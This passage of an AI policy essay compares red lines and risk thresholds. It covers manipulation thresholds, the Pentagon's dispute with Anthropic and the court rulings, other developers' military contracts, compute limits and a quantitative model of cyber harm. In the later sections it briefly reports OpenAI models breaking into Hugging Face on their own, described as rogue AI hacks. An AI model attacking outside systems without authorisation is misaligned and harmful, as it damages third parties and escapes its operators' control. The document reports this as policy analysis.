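Article 5 protects individuals from manipulation, whereas developers' thresholds mostly concern effects on whole societies. The EU Code of Practice is closer to the developers' thresholds. Under the heading "harmful manipulation", it says developers must assess whether a model could help distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

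Google DeepMind added a threshold for manipulation in September 2025 and described it as exploratory. A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, and this is expected to cause additional harm at severe scale. Like the company's cyber threshold, it depends on the size of the harm as well as the model's skill.

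OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The first version, from December 2023, had a persuasion category with a Critical level for a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for how models behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

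The revised framework's criteria also fit persuasion badly. OpenAI now tracks a danger only if, among other things, the harm could be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and would be either immediate or impossible to remedy. A model that slowly shifted public opinion before an election might do great damage and still meet neither criterion. The measures OpenAI uses instead work mostly after release. Investigators can close the accounts of a propaganda campaign, but these measures include no threshold that would stop OpenAI from releasing a model too persuasive to control.

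A year later, OpenAI included manipulation again in its Frontier Governance Framework. Anthropic's main policy has no manipulation threshold, and California's SB 53 does not list manipulation as a catastrophic risk.

Article 5 and Google DeepMind's threshold can each exclude cases that are central to the other. An app that deceives a pensioner into giving away their savings could violate Article 5, but harm to one person is far below the severe scale that Google DeepMind's threshold requires. A model that could swing a national election might reach that threshold without violating Article 5 if nobody has yet put it on the market or used it.

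### Anthropic's two exceptions

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic tested whether a developer could keep a red line that its own government opposed. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial ones. The military terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret clearance while those terms applied.

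In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions and kept the two. Its chief executive explained why in Amodei (2026), *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, using the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon:

- Surveillance. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life, at massive scale. Amodei considered this incompatible with democratic values, and thought it legal only because the law had not caught up.
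- Weapons. Today's models are too unreliable to select and attack targets with no human involved. Amodei thought such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, and offered to help make them more reliable.

Only the surveillance line is a matter of principle. The weapons line is closer to a conditional commitment, because better models and proper oversight could meet its conditions. But the Pentagon objected to both lines because they would let a supplier decide what the military could lawfully do.

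On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei called the threats contradictory, because one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other Claude as essential. He refused on 26 February.

The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that Hegseth had no legal power to restrict contractors' other work. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. A day later his under secretary, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about the draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here".

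Michael's memorandum justifying the designation cited Anthropic's terms, its "increasingly hostile" conduct in the press, and the possibility that it might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He also wrote that Anthropic had demanded a role in approving operations. He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them to get an exception to a red line. The Pentagon took this as a demand for a veto, though Anthropic may have meant it as flexibility.

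### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2–1 for the government. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length.

| Question | California court | D.C. Circuit majority |
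|---|---|---|
| Who can be a supply-chain risk? | An adversary who might sabotage or subvert a system | Any person who might manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Does the supplier's motive matter? | Yes | No |
| Could Anthropic interfere with Claude? | It cannot access or change a model once the Pentagon has it | It shapes each new version through training |
| Was this retaliation for speech? | Yes, for criticising the government | No, the Pentagon acted over a contract term |
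| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No, it should have had one beforehand | A later one was enough |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation stands |

The first two differences come from the statutes, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. The statutes don't explain the disagreement over retaliation as easily, since both courts applied the First Amendment to much the same events.

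Judge Karen Henderson dissented in Washington. She thought the broader law also required deceptive or subversive acts, and did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider...*

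The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

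OpenAI signed a contract for classified work on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) lists Anthropic's two red lines and a third on high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit. But the contract allows "all lawful purposes", and the red lines are mostly tied to existing law.

The Pentagon may not use OpenAI's system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The main policy, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and a review of new systems, but does not ban autonomous weapons. The clause therefore permits any weapon that the policy permits. OpenAI also treats running its models only in the cloud as a safeguard, because it says a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. This argument is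 persuasive for a drone that has to work without a radio link, but less so for one that stays connected.

Within days, OpenAI and the Pentagon amended the surveillance clause to ban "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance, including through personal data bought from companies, the practice Amodei had complained about. But a former Pentagon official told The Intercept (2026) that the word "intentional" was a "get out of jail free card", and Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called OpenAI's claims about the deal "misleading at best".

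OpenAI accepted weaker wording than Anthropic wanted but kept more ability to check how its system is used. It runs its own filters on the system, has staff with security clearances working with the Pentagon, and says it could end the contract after a violation. Anthropic's restrictions banned certain uses outright, but the California court found that Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see how the military used Claude.

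It is unclear how much OpenAI's filters restrict the Pentagon. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that calls for models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the document was a draft, that it rejected the language, and that the final agreement does not contain it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. The corresponding section of the later classified contract is blacked out.

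Less is public about Google and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that both companies, like OpenAI and Anthropic, signed prototype contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025. In February 2026, Axios reported that xAI had accepted "all lawful use" for classified work. In April, The Information reported that Google had agreed to let its AI be used for any lawful government purpose. Google's contract reportedly says that its AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no veto. Google had dropped its own public pledge against weapons and surveillance AI in February 2025.

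### A company's line against a government's wishes

Anthropic kept its red line by never agreeing to either use, but its refusal did not prevent them. Michael said that by September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A supplier can enforce a red line only while the customer cannot easily switch, and by then military users had both ChatGPT and Grok.

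The designation also increased what Anthropic could lose by keeping its red line. Both courts accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, so Anthropic was always at risk of losing the contract. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a company can also become a national security risk by openly insisting on its terms. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice. If the ruling survives, other developers will have a strong reason not to write such red lines into defence contracts.

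The government's side has a serious case. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the military cannot depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. Some of the Pentagon's critics also dislike companies having this power. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI engineer at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept it was worrying that private corporations make decisions in war that are "ultimately state obligations".

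Neither objection applies to a limit set by Congress. If Congress banned the mass analysis of purchased data about Americans, a contract for "all lawful uses" would exclude it, whichever company supplied the model. Anthropic's surveillance line was a substitute for a law that did not exist, and without that law, its rivals could undercut it by offering looser terms.

### Nuclear command and autonomous weapons

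Governments have agreed on one narrow military red line. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment is a single sentence with no means of verification. It covers only the decision itself, so a president could launch in response to an AI system's false report of incoming missiles without violating it.

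The United States, Britain and France had made a broader commitment in 2022 to keep humans in control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions about using nuclear weapons. Those actions would include early warning. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, but the United States and Russia voted against it.

States have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a result. The Secretary-General and the Red Cross asked for a binding treaty by 2026, and the convention's expert group had a mandate to finish its work by the review conference in November 2026. No such treaty is in force. The General Assembly has voted for more talks by large majorities, including 166 to 3 in December 2024,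 but the United States joined Russia in opposing the following year's resolution.

The Geneva negotiators' draft would ban autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and set rules for the rest. China also supports banning some autonomous weapons, but its proposed definition covers only weapons that are lethal, operate with no human involvement, cannot be switched off, kill indiscriminately and evolve by themselves. A drone that chose and attacked its own targets but had an off switch would be outside China's ban. The Pentagon's directive could allow such a drone after review, but Anthropic would refuse to supply the model for it, at least until models became more reliable.

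## Thresholds: how much danger triggers each line

Red lines on military use mostly depend on whether a person is in control. With biological weapons or cyber attack, the danger grows by degrees as models improve, so whoever draws the line has to decide how much is too much. That point is a threshold, and issuers define it in three ways:

- A risk threshold limits how likely and how severe a harm may be. A complete one gives a severity, a probability and a period, such as a chance of at most one in 10,000 a year of an attack that kills more than 1,000 people.
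- A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a known pathogen.
- A compute threshold is an amount of calculation used in training, counted in floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications).

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses these terms differently. It includes adequate safeguards in its definition of a capability threshold, and uses "red line" for a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards.

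### From a tolerable risk to a list of models

In principle, the three kinds of threshold fit together. Society decides how much risk it will tolerate, specialists work out which capabilities would exceed that risk, and regulators use compute to choose which models to test for those capabilities.

Suppose a parliament accepts the one-in-10,000 figure above as the most risk that any one model may add. Risk modellers estimate that ten groups a year would seriously attempt such an attack with the model's help. The model may then add about one in 100,000 to each group's chance of success. The modellers set the capability threshold at the skills that would add more than this. Finally, the regulator requires tests of every model trained with more than, say, 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros).

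The middle step is the weakest. Nobody knows how many groups would try, and if the number were 100 instead of ten, the allowance would fall to one in a million. Testers also cannot measure such small chances directly. An experiment with a few dozen novices might show that a model doubles their success at a laboratory task, but it cannot detect a change of one in 100,000. So the capability threshold depends heavily on judgement, even when the risk threshold looks exact.

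Aviation regulators set much lower limits. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. But aviation regulators have long records of how aircraft parts fail, while frontier models are new, change constantly and have many uses. Some participants in the meeting that the post describes replied that the nuclear industry was also new when people there began discussing thresholds. *AI risk thresholds*, a set of proposals by the think tank CFG for the Paris summit of February 2025, recommended starting with experts' best guesses and refining them later, as regulators have done in radiology and food safety.

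### Deaths and damage

Hardly any text on AI safety sets a complete risk threshold, with both a severity and a probability of harm. Several give only the severity. For example, California's SB 53 covers a "foreseeable and material risk" of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The law doesn't specify how likely a risk must be to count as "material", so two developers could agree on the possible harm and still disagree about whether the law covers it.

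New York's legislature originally set the RAISE Act's threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries. Later amendments changed it to match the threshold in California's SB 53. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes that law as inspired by SB 53.

| Text | Deaths or injuries | Damage | What the figure is for |
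|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, serious incidents | One death, or serious harm to one person's health | Serious harm to property or the environment; no figure | Deciding which incidents developers must report |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as amended | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion | Defining the risks that developers must assess |
| Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal bill | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion | Limiting when the government may block a model |
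| xAI's framework | More than 100 deaths | More than $1 billion | Defining catastrophic misuse |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Choosing which dangers to track |
| Anthropic's main policy, new weapons | No figure; the policy refers to COVID-19, which has over seven million recorded deaths | No figure | Part of a capability threshold |
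| Google DeepMind's and Meta's frameworks, China's AI Safety Governance Framework, IDAIS statement | No figure | No figure | |

The EU Code of Practice does not give a number of deaths at which a risk becomes unacceptable. China's rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents put an incident in the most serious class if it causes a direct loss of 100 million yuan (about $14 million), but these rules cover all network incidents, whether or not AI played a part.

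The same number can be strict in one text and lax in another, depending on what it triggers. SB 53 uses 50 deaths to define which risks a developer must consider before anyone has been hurt. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reported that Anthropic's draft bill used the same figures as a condition for blocking a model. A government would have had to show a danger on that scale before it could act, so a model that threatened 40 lives would not have met the condition. Safety advocates objected that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic said it would revise the bill, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

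### Which models and companies the laws cover

The American figures apply only to models trained with enough compute. Developers can roughly estimate compute in advance, because training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token of text. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold but below California's.

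| Law | Training compute | Size of the company |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations | No revenue test |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as amended | More than 10^26 | Annual revenue above $500 million for the main duties |
| US executive order of 2023 (rescinded January 2025) | More than 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | No revenue test |
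| South Korea's AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 | No revenue test for the safety duties |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework | No figure | No figure |

The EU presumes that a model above its threshold poses systemic risk. The developer can try to rebut this, and the European Commission can also designate a smaller model, for instance because many businesses use it. South Korea uses a revenue test to decide which foreign companies with no office there must appoint a local representative. The requirement applies if a company had total revenue of at least a trillion won (about $700 million) in the previous year, or if it passes a lower limit for AI revenue or a limit for daily users.

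Revenue tests spare small companies the cost of compliance. They have little to do with danger, since a start-up with few customers could still train a model that helps make a pathogen. In California, such a start-up would have to report serious incidents if it used more than 10^26 operations to train its model, but it would not have to publish a safety framework.

### One incident under several texts

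Imagine that an AI agent, acting without supervision, breaks into a hospital group's network and shuts it down. Sixty people die and the damage comes to $400 million. The developer has annual revenue of $2 billion and sells the model in Europe, the United States and South Korea. The table shows how each text applies to this incident, with each company framework applied as if that company had developed the model.

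| Text | If training took 2 × 10^26 operations | If training took 5 × 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, serious incidents | Triggered by the first death | Triggered by the first death |
| SB 53, and the RAISE Act as amended | Triggered, with more than 50 deaths | Not triggered, because the model is too small |
| RAISE Act's original figures | Not triggered | Not triggered |
| South Korea's safety duties | Apply already, whatever the death toll | Do not apply |
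| xAI's definition of catastrophic misuse | Not triggered | Not triggered |
| OpenAI's definition of severe harm | Not triggered | Not triggered |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework | No figure to apply | No figure to apply |

The hospital attack would have to kill at least 30 times as many people to reach OpenAI's "thousands". OpenAI might still have acted on the model long before the attack, since its cyber thresholds depend on what a model can do.

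SB 53 also counts harm per incident. If the agent had instead attacked ten hospitals on separate occasions and killed ten people each time, 100 people would have died, but no single attack would have killed more than 50. The severity test would be met only if the attacks counted as one incident, and a developer could argue either way.

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the incident fell below the thresholds altogether. Nobody died, and California requires a report on loss of control only if it causes death or injury, though deception by a model is a separate ground for reporting. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover the break-in. Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the broader bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, called this gap in SB 53 a mistake. A law meant to produce early evidence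 of danger arguably needs a lower threshold for reporting than for anything else, because most of that evidence comes from near misses.

### The baseline and the safeguards

A developer can raise or lower a threshold in practice, without rewording it, by choosing a different baseline. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes an experiment in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with a model and some without. The model will probably look dangerous if the group without it has only textbooks and a search engine, but it may appear to add very little if that group has last year's chatbot.

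The other choice is whether to judge the danger before or after safeguards. In an invented example that involves both choices, a policy forbids any model that adds ten or more successful cyber attacks a year. There would be 10 such attacks a year without AI, 16 with today's public models, and 22 with a rival's new model. The developer's own new model would bring the total to 30 without safeguards and 24 with them.

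| Baseline | Attacks added, before safeguards | Attacks added, after safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20: over the line | 14: over the line |
| Today's public models | 14: over the line | 8: under the line |
| A rival's new model | 8: under the line | 2: under the line |

There is a reasonable case for comparing a model with its rivals. If attackers can already get equivalent help elsewhere, withholding one more model prevents few attacks, and defenders lose a useful tool. But every developer can make this argument, and small increases compound. If five successive models each increase attacks by 30%, the total reaches about 3.7 times the original (1.3^5). A rival may also withdraw its model or improve its filters, which would make the developer's estimate of what attackers can get elsewhere wrong. This is less likely if the rival has published its model's weights, the numbers that make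 up the trained model, because it cannot recall the copies.

Judging danger before safeguards are added gives earlier warning and shows what would happen if someone stole the model and removed its filters. In the example, the total would return to 30. Judging danger with safeguards in place comes closer to what the public faces while they work. A developer can use the first method to decide whether a model needs safeguards, then the second to decide whether the safeguards are good enough. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers' capability thresholds in the first sense, as abilities that would pose intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards. Readers may be confused when one company announces that its model is below a threshold because of its filters, and another says that its own model is above a similar threshold but safe to release, because the two models might be equally dangerous.

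### Why compute thresholds age

Frontier training has moved away from the compute figures in American law. In early December 2026, Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of these models had advanced the frontier, and many used considerably less than 10^26, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on LessWrong. The count includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining.

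SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later training. Most of 2026's Claude models fall below that threshold, so they are not legally frontier models, though some were among the best in the world. The law may still cover Anthropic, because some of its models may be larger; one LessWrong commenter thought Mythos and Fable probably exceeded the threshold. But California's duties for releasing a frontier model would not apply to the smaller models.

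Better algorithms are one reason for the mismatch. In the example Anthropic used for its test of automated research, algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a level of ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 3.3 × 10^25 in a year and 1.1 × 10^25 in two. Soon afterwards, the number of operations would fall below the EU's threshold too, though the model would be just as dangerous.

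*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) notes that early rules focused on the compute used for pretraining, while reinforcement learning and the compute a model uses when it answers have since grown in importance. Lawmakers can include reinforcement learning in the compute total, as California did. Counting the compute used for answers is harder, because it depends on how long the model runs on each question, and a customer can increase it after training ends.

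Critics also complain that compute thresholds are too low. On 30 November David Sacks objected to a proposed American cutoff of 10^25, which he put at about a hundredth of what leading models use, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. He thought it would burden small developers and help the richest laboratories. Kaplan's disclosure four days later weakens the hundredfold estimate, at least for Anthropic. If some leading models use less than 10^26, they use less than ten times the proposed cutoff. The concern about small developers is still fair, because a threshold low enough to include efficient frontier models will also include some older, weaker models that used compute inefficiently.

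The problem is more serious for international agreements, because some proposals rely on monitoring the few computing clusters large enough to train dangerous models. As backslashN pointed out, this works less well if a developer can train a frontier model on a cluster too small to be monitored.

### Compute as a first filter

Compute still has an advantage over the other thresholds because a developer knows it before the model exists. A regulator can tell a company in advance that it will have to test its next model, whereas nobody can measure a model's capabilities until it exists. Brundage and colleagues add that imperfect measures of this kind are easier to administer and more predictable for companies. Their own definition of frontier AI, performance no more than a year behind the best on general benchmarks, tracks ability more closely. But a company might not know whether the definition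 covered it until it saw its rivals' scores, and a specialised biological model could be dangerous even if it did badly on general benchmarks.

How accurate a filter must be depends on what happens to the models it catches. Testing a harmless model takes some of the developer's time and money, but a regulator that never tests a dangerous one may learn of the danger only from an attack. This favours a low compute threshold followed by a cheap first test, with quick exemptions for models that prove harmless. Brundage and colleagues discuss such exemptions, which would answer part of Sacks's objection. A low threshold followed immediately by expensive duties would be much harder to defend.

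The thresholds that determine which models a law covers also need updating as they become outdated. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom requested, called thresholds imperfect but necessary and recommended ways to change both the numbers and the metrics. SB 53 requires a state agency to review the law's definitions every year from 2027, but the agency can only recommend changes to the legislature. The European Commission can amend the EU's compute threshold without a new Act. Lawmakers could also base coverage on a company's total spending on AI development, which would keep a large laboratory under supervision even if each of its models needed less compute.

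### What 166 experts thought

Schuett and colleagues, from the OECD, the Centre for the Governance of AI and Oxford, surveyed experts on all these questions in September and October 2024. They invited 379 people, mostly from the OECD's network of AI experts, and 166 took part. Of the respondents who gave their sector, about a quarter were academics, and between a fifth and a quarter came from each of the public sector, the private sector and civil society. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

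| Statement, in short | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence the setting of thresholds | 1.54 |
| Companies should pause while a model is over a red line | 1.27 |
| Compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| Companies should pause if a model is over a capability threshold and they lack adequate safeguards | 0.83 |
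| Compute should help identify systems that need closer examination | 0.68 |
| Thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers | 0.62 |
| Exceeding a risk threshold should automatically bar release | 0.00 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The automatic bar received a zero, even though participants wanted a threshold above which risk counts as unacceptable (1.25). Schuett and colleagues attribute the zero mainly to the unreliability of current risk estimates. Participants apparently did not trust these estimates enough to base decisions on them automatically.

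Participants disagreed about compute more than any other subject. Those from the private sector slightly opposed using it to choose systems for closer examination (−0.17), while the others supported it (0.79). Of the 45 participants in a separate public consultation, 26 said compute thresholds should complement other kinds, and three thought compute was enough by itself.

The survey is better evidence of what AI policy specialists thought in 2024 than of where any threshold should be. The sample was not random, and many participants skipped questions. Nobody asked them directly whether thresholds were a good idea, so the questionnaire may have encouraged them to assume they were. They also answered before developers had moved much of their effort into reinforcement learning, a shift that might have lowered their opinion of compute further.

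They disagreed most strongly with letting companies set thresholds alone. They preferred panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08). For capability thresholds, practice in 2026 is close to the option they liked least, because developers write their own even under SB 53 and the EU Code.

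## Translating different thresholds into a common measure

When developers write their own thresholds, outsiders cannot easily tell whether two thresholds mark the same amount of danger. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues tried to convert the thresholds of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind into shared units. They wanted a minimum threshold that every developer would observe, with each free to be stricter, and a way for outsiders to check it. They proposed a minimum for cyberattacks, measured in dollars of expected harm, and one for automated AI research, measured in speed of progress. They could not derive one for biological weapons.

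### Where the method comes from

The idea of using expected harm comes from Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung's 2024 paper *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, which has the same title as the OECD post. They argued that limits on risk are more principled than limits on capability, because risk limits concern harm directly and can use the same unit for different dangers. But they thought estimates of AI risk were too unreliable for deciding whether a company may release a model. They advised companies to define a tolerable risk, use it to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds. Anterola and colleagues follow this advice. A model that crosses their cyber floor needs stronger safeguards and closer scrutiny, but the developer may still be able to release it.

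The method for estimating harm comes from *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). The paper first describes an attack step by step and estimates the harm it does without AI. It then chooses a benchmark to indicate what a model adds. The best models must still score well below the maximum on this benchmark, researchers must accept it as meaningful, and its tasks must resemble the attack.

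Experts then estimate, for example, how likely a criminal gang would be to develop a certain type of malware with a model that can solve coding tasks up to a given difficulty. They give a best guess, a range and their confidence in the range. A computer repeatedly draws values from these ranges to produce a distribution of total harm. As a small check, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity expert for review, and the expert objected to all three.

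A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025), includes a simple version of the calculation for ransomware. In it, ten gangs each make 200 attacks a year, 6.4% of the attacks succeed, and each success does $0.8 million of damage, for a total of about $102 million a year. As a check, the researchers calculated that the gangs would earn about $210,000 a year per member before costs, and judged that plausible.

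### The equation for expected harm

Anterola and colleagues calculate the expected harm from each type of attack, which they call a pathway:

E[H] = N × P × h

- E[H] is the expected harm from that pathway in a year.
- N is the number of attempts in a year.
- P is the probability that an attempt succeeds.
- h is the average harm done by a successful attempt.

They then subtract the harm that would have happened anyway, and add up the differences across all pathways (Σ means "the sum of"):

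Added harm = Σ (E[H] with AI − E[H] without AI)

Finally, they multiply by *s*, which depends on the release condition, meaning how people can reach the model:

Added harm under a release condition = *s* × added harm with public access

The multiplier is close to zero if only vetted customers can use the model, 1 if anyone can use it through the developer's public interface, and 2 if anyone can download the weights, since users can then remove the safeguards and run as many copies as they like. The same model can therefore exceed a limit when anyone can download it but stay below that limit when only vetted customers have access.

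### The cyber example

The calculation starts from an estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate includes spending on defence as well as losses. Anterola and colleagues divide the $500 billion among ten pathways, from mass phishing to attacks on a whole country. For example, ransomware against large companies accounts for $100 billion, based on 50,000 attempts a year, half of which succeed and cost $4 million each.

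The evidence about AI comes from The Last Ones, a simulated company network built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). An attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens per run. No model released before 2026 had completed the attack. In April, GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten runs, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview later completed it in six of ten.

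For the ransomware pathway, Anterola and colleagues assume that public access to Mythos Preview would lead to 10% more attempts, or 5,000 more a year. They use the model's result on the range, 0.6, as the success rate of these attempts. The added harm is then 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year. Across all ten pathways, the total is $67.9 billion a year.

They compare this total with $1 billion, the damage figure in California's SB 53. To stay below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% (1 ÷ 67.9) of the level under public access. The table shows their results for each release condition.

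| Release condition | Multiplier | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60, depending on the attacker | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.001 to 0.09, depending on the attacker | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | About 0 | Less than $0.01 billion |

The multipliers for vetted access are higher for more sophisticated attackers, because a hostile state can pose as a legitimate customer more easily than an amateur can.

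### How much of this is guesswork

Most of the inputs are the paper's own guesses, as it acknowledges. These include how to divide the $500 billion, how many extra attacks a model would prompt, most of the success rates and all the multipliers. The paper does not use Murray and colleagues' expert panels or calculate a distribution of outcomes. The results also scale with the baseline, so the 1.5% target could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 7% across the baseline's confidence interval.

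The added harm from public access stays above $1 billion even at the bottom of that interval, so this conclusion is fairly robust within the model. The result for vetted customers is much weaker, because the added harm would exceed $1 billion if vetting let through just over three times the guessed amount of risk.

The 60% success rate is also doubtful. When Anterola and colleagues multiplied the chances of success at each stage of an attack, taken mostly from the ransomware study, they got about 8% (0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80). They call the sevenfold gap an open question and use the higher figure.

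The $67.9 billion estimate is presented as an upper bound because it ignores AI's help to defenders. If defensive AI prevented three quarters of the added harm from phishing and other simple attacks, the total would fall to about $30.7 billion. But the estimate may not be an upper bound, because it counts only the new attempts that AI prompts and assumes that existing attackers become no more successful. If the 50,000 existing ransomware attempts also succeeded 60% of the time instead of 50%, the added harm from ransomware would rise from $12 billion to $32 billion.

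A more basic problem is that the total hardly depends on the skill that the cyber range measures. With the paper's other inputs unchanged, a model that completed none of the ten runs would still add $49.9 billion a year, mostly through phishing, fraud and simple malware. Its developer would have to cut exposure to 2% of public access, compared with 1.5% for Mythos Preview. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds are meant to separate models like these two, but both models' expected harm is far over the limit.

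The near-zero multiplier for internal use covers misuse by staff and theft of the model, but not a model that attacks outsiders on its own, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face in the month the paper came out.

### A yearly total and a single incident

SB 53's $1 billion applies to a single incident, whereas the $67.9 billion is a yearly total for the whole world. The largest part, $19.2 billion, comes from about 1.9 million successful phishing attacks at $10,000 each, far below the legal figure. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and say they use $1 billion only as a rough reference point.

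The same inputs give a very different answer if we count large incidents instead. Only two of the ten pathways, attacks on critical infrastructure and attacks on a whole country, cause more than $1 billion in harm on average. With public access to Mythos Preview, the figures imply 0.0024 extra successes a year for the first and 0.00024 for the second, or about one extra incident every 380 years in total. Attacks through software suppliers would add about one success every three years, with an average harm of $500 million, and some of those might exceed $1 billion.

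The same table can be read as showing that the model is 68 times over the limit or that it very rarely adds a billion-dollar incident. The second reading is closer to SB 53, but it relies on some of the weakest guesses, such as a 0.2% success rate for attacks on critical infrastructure.

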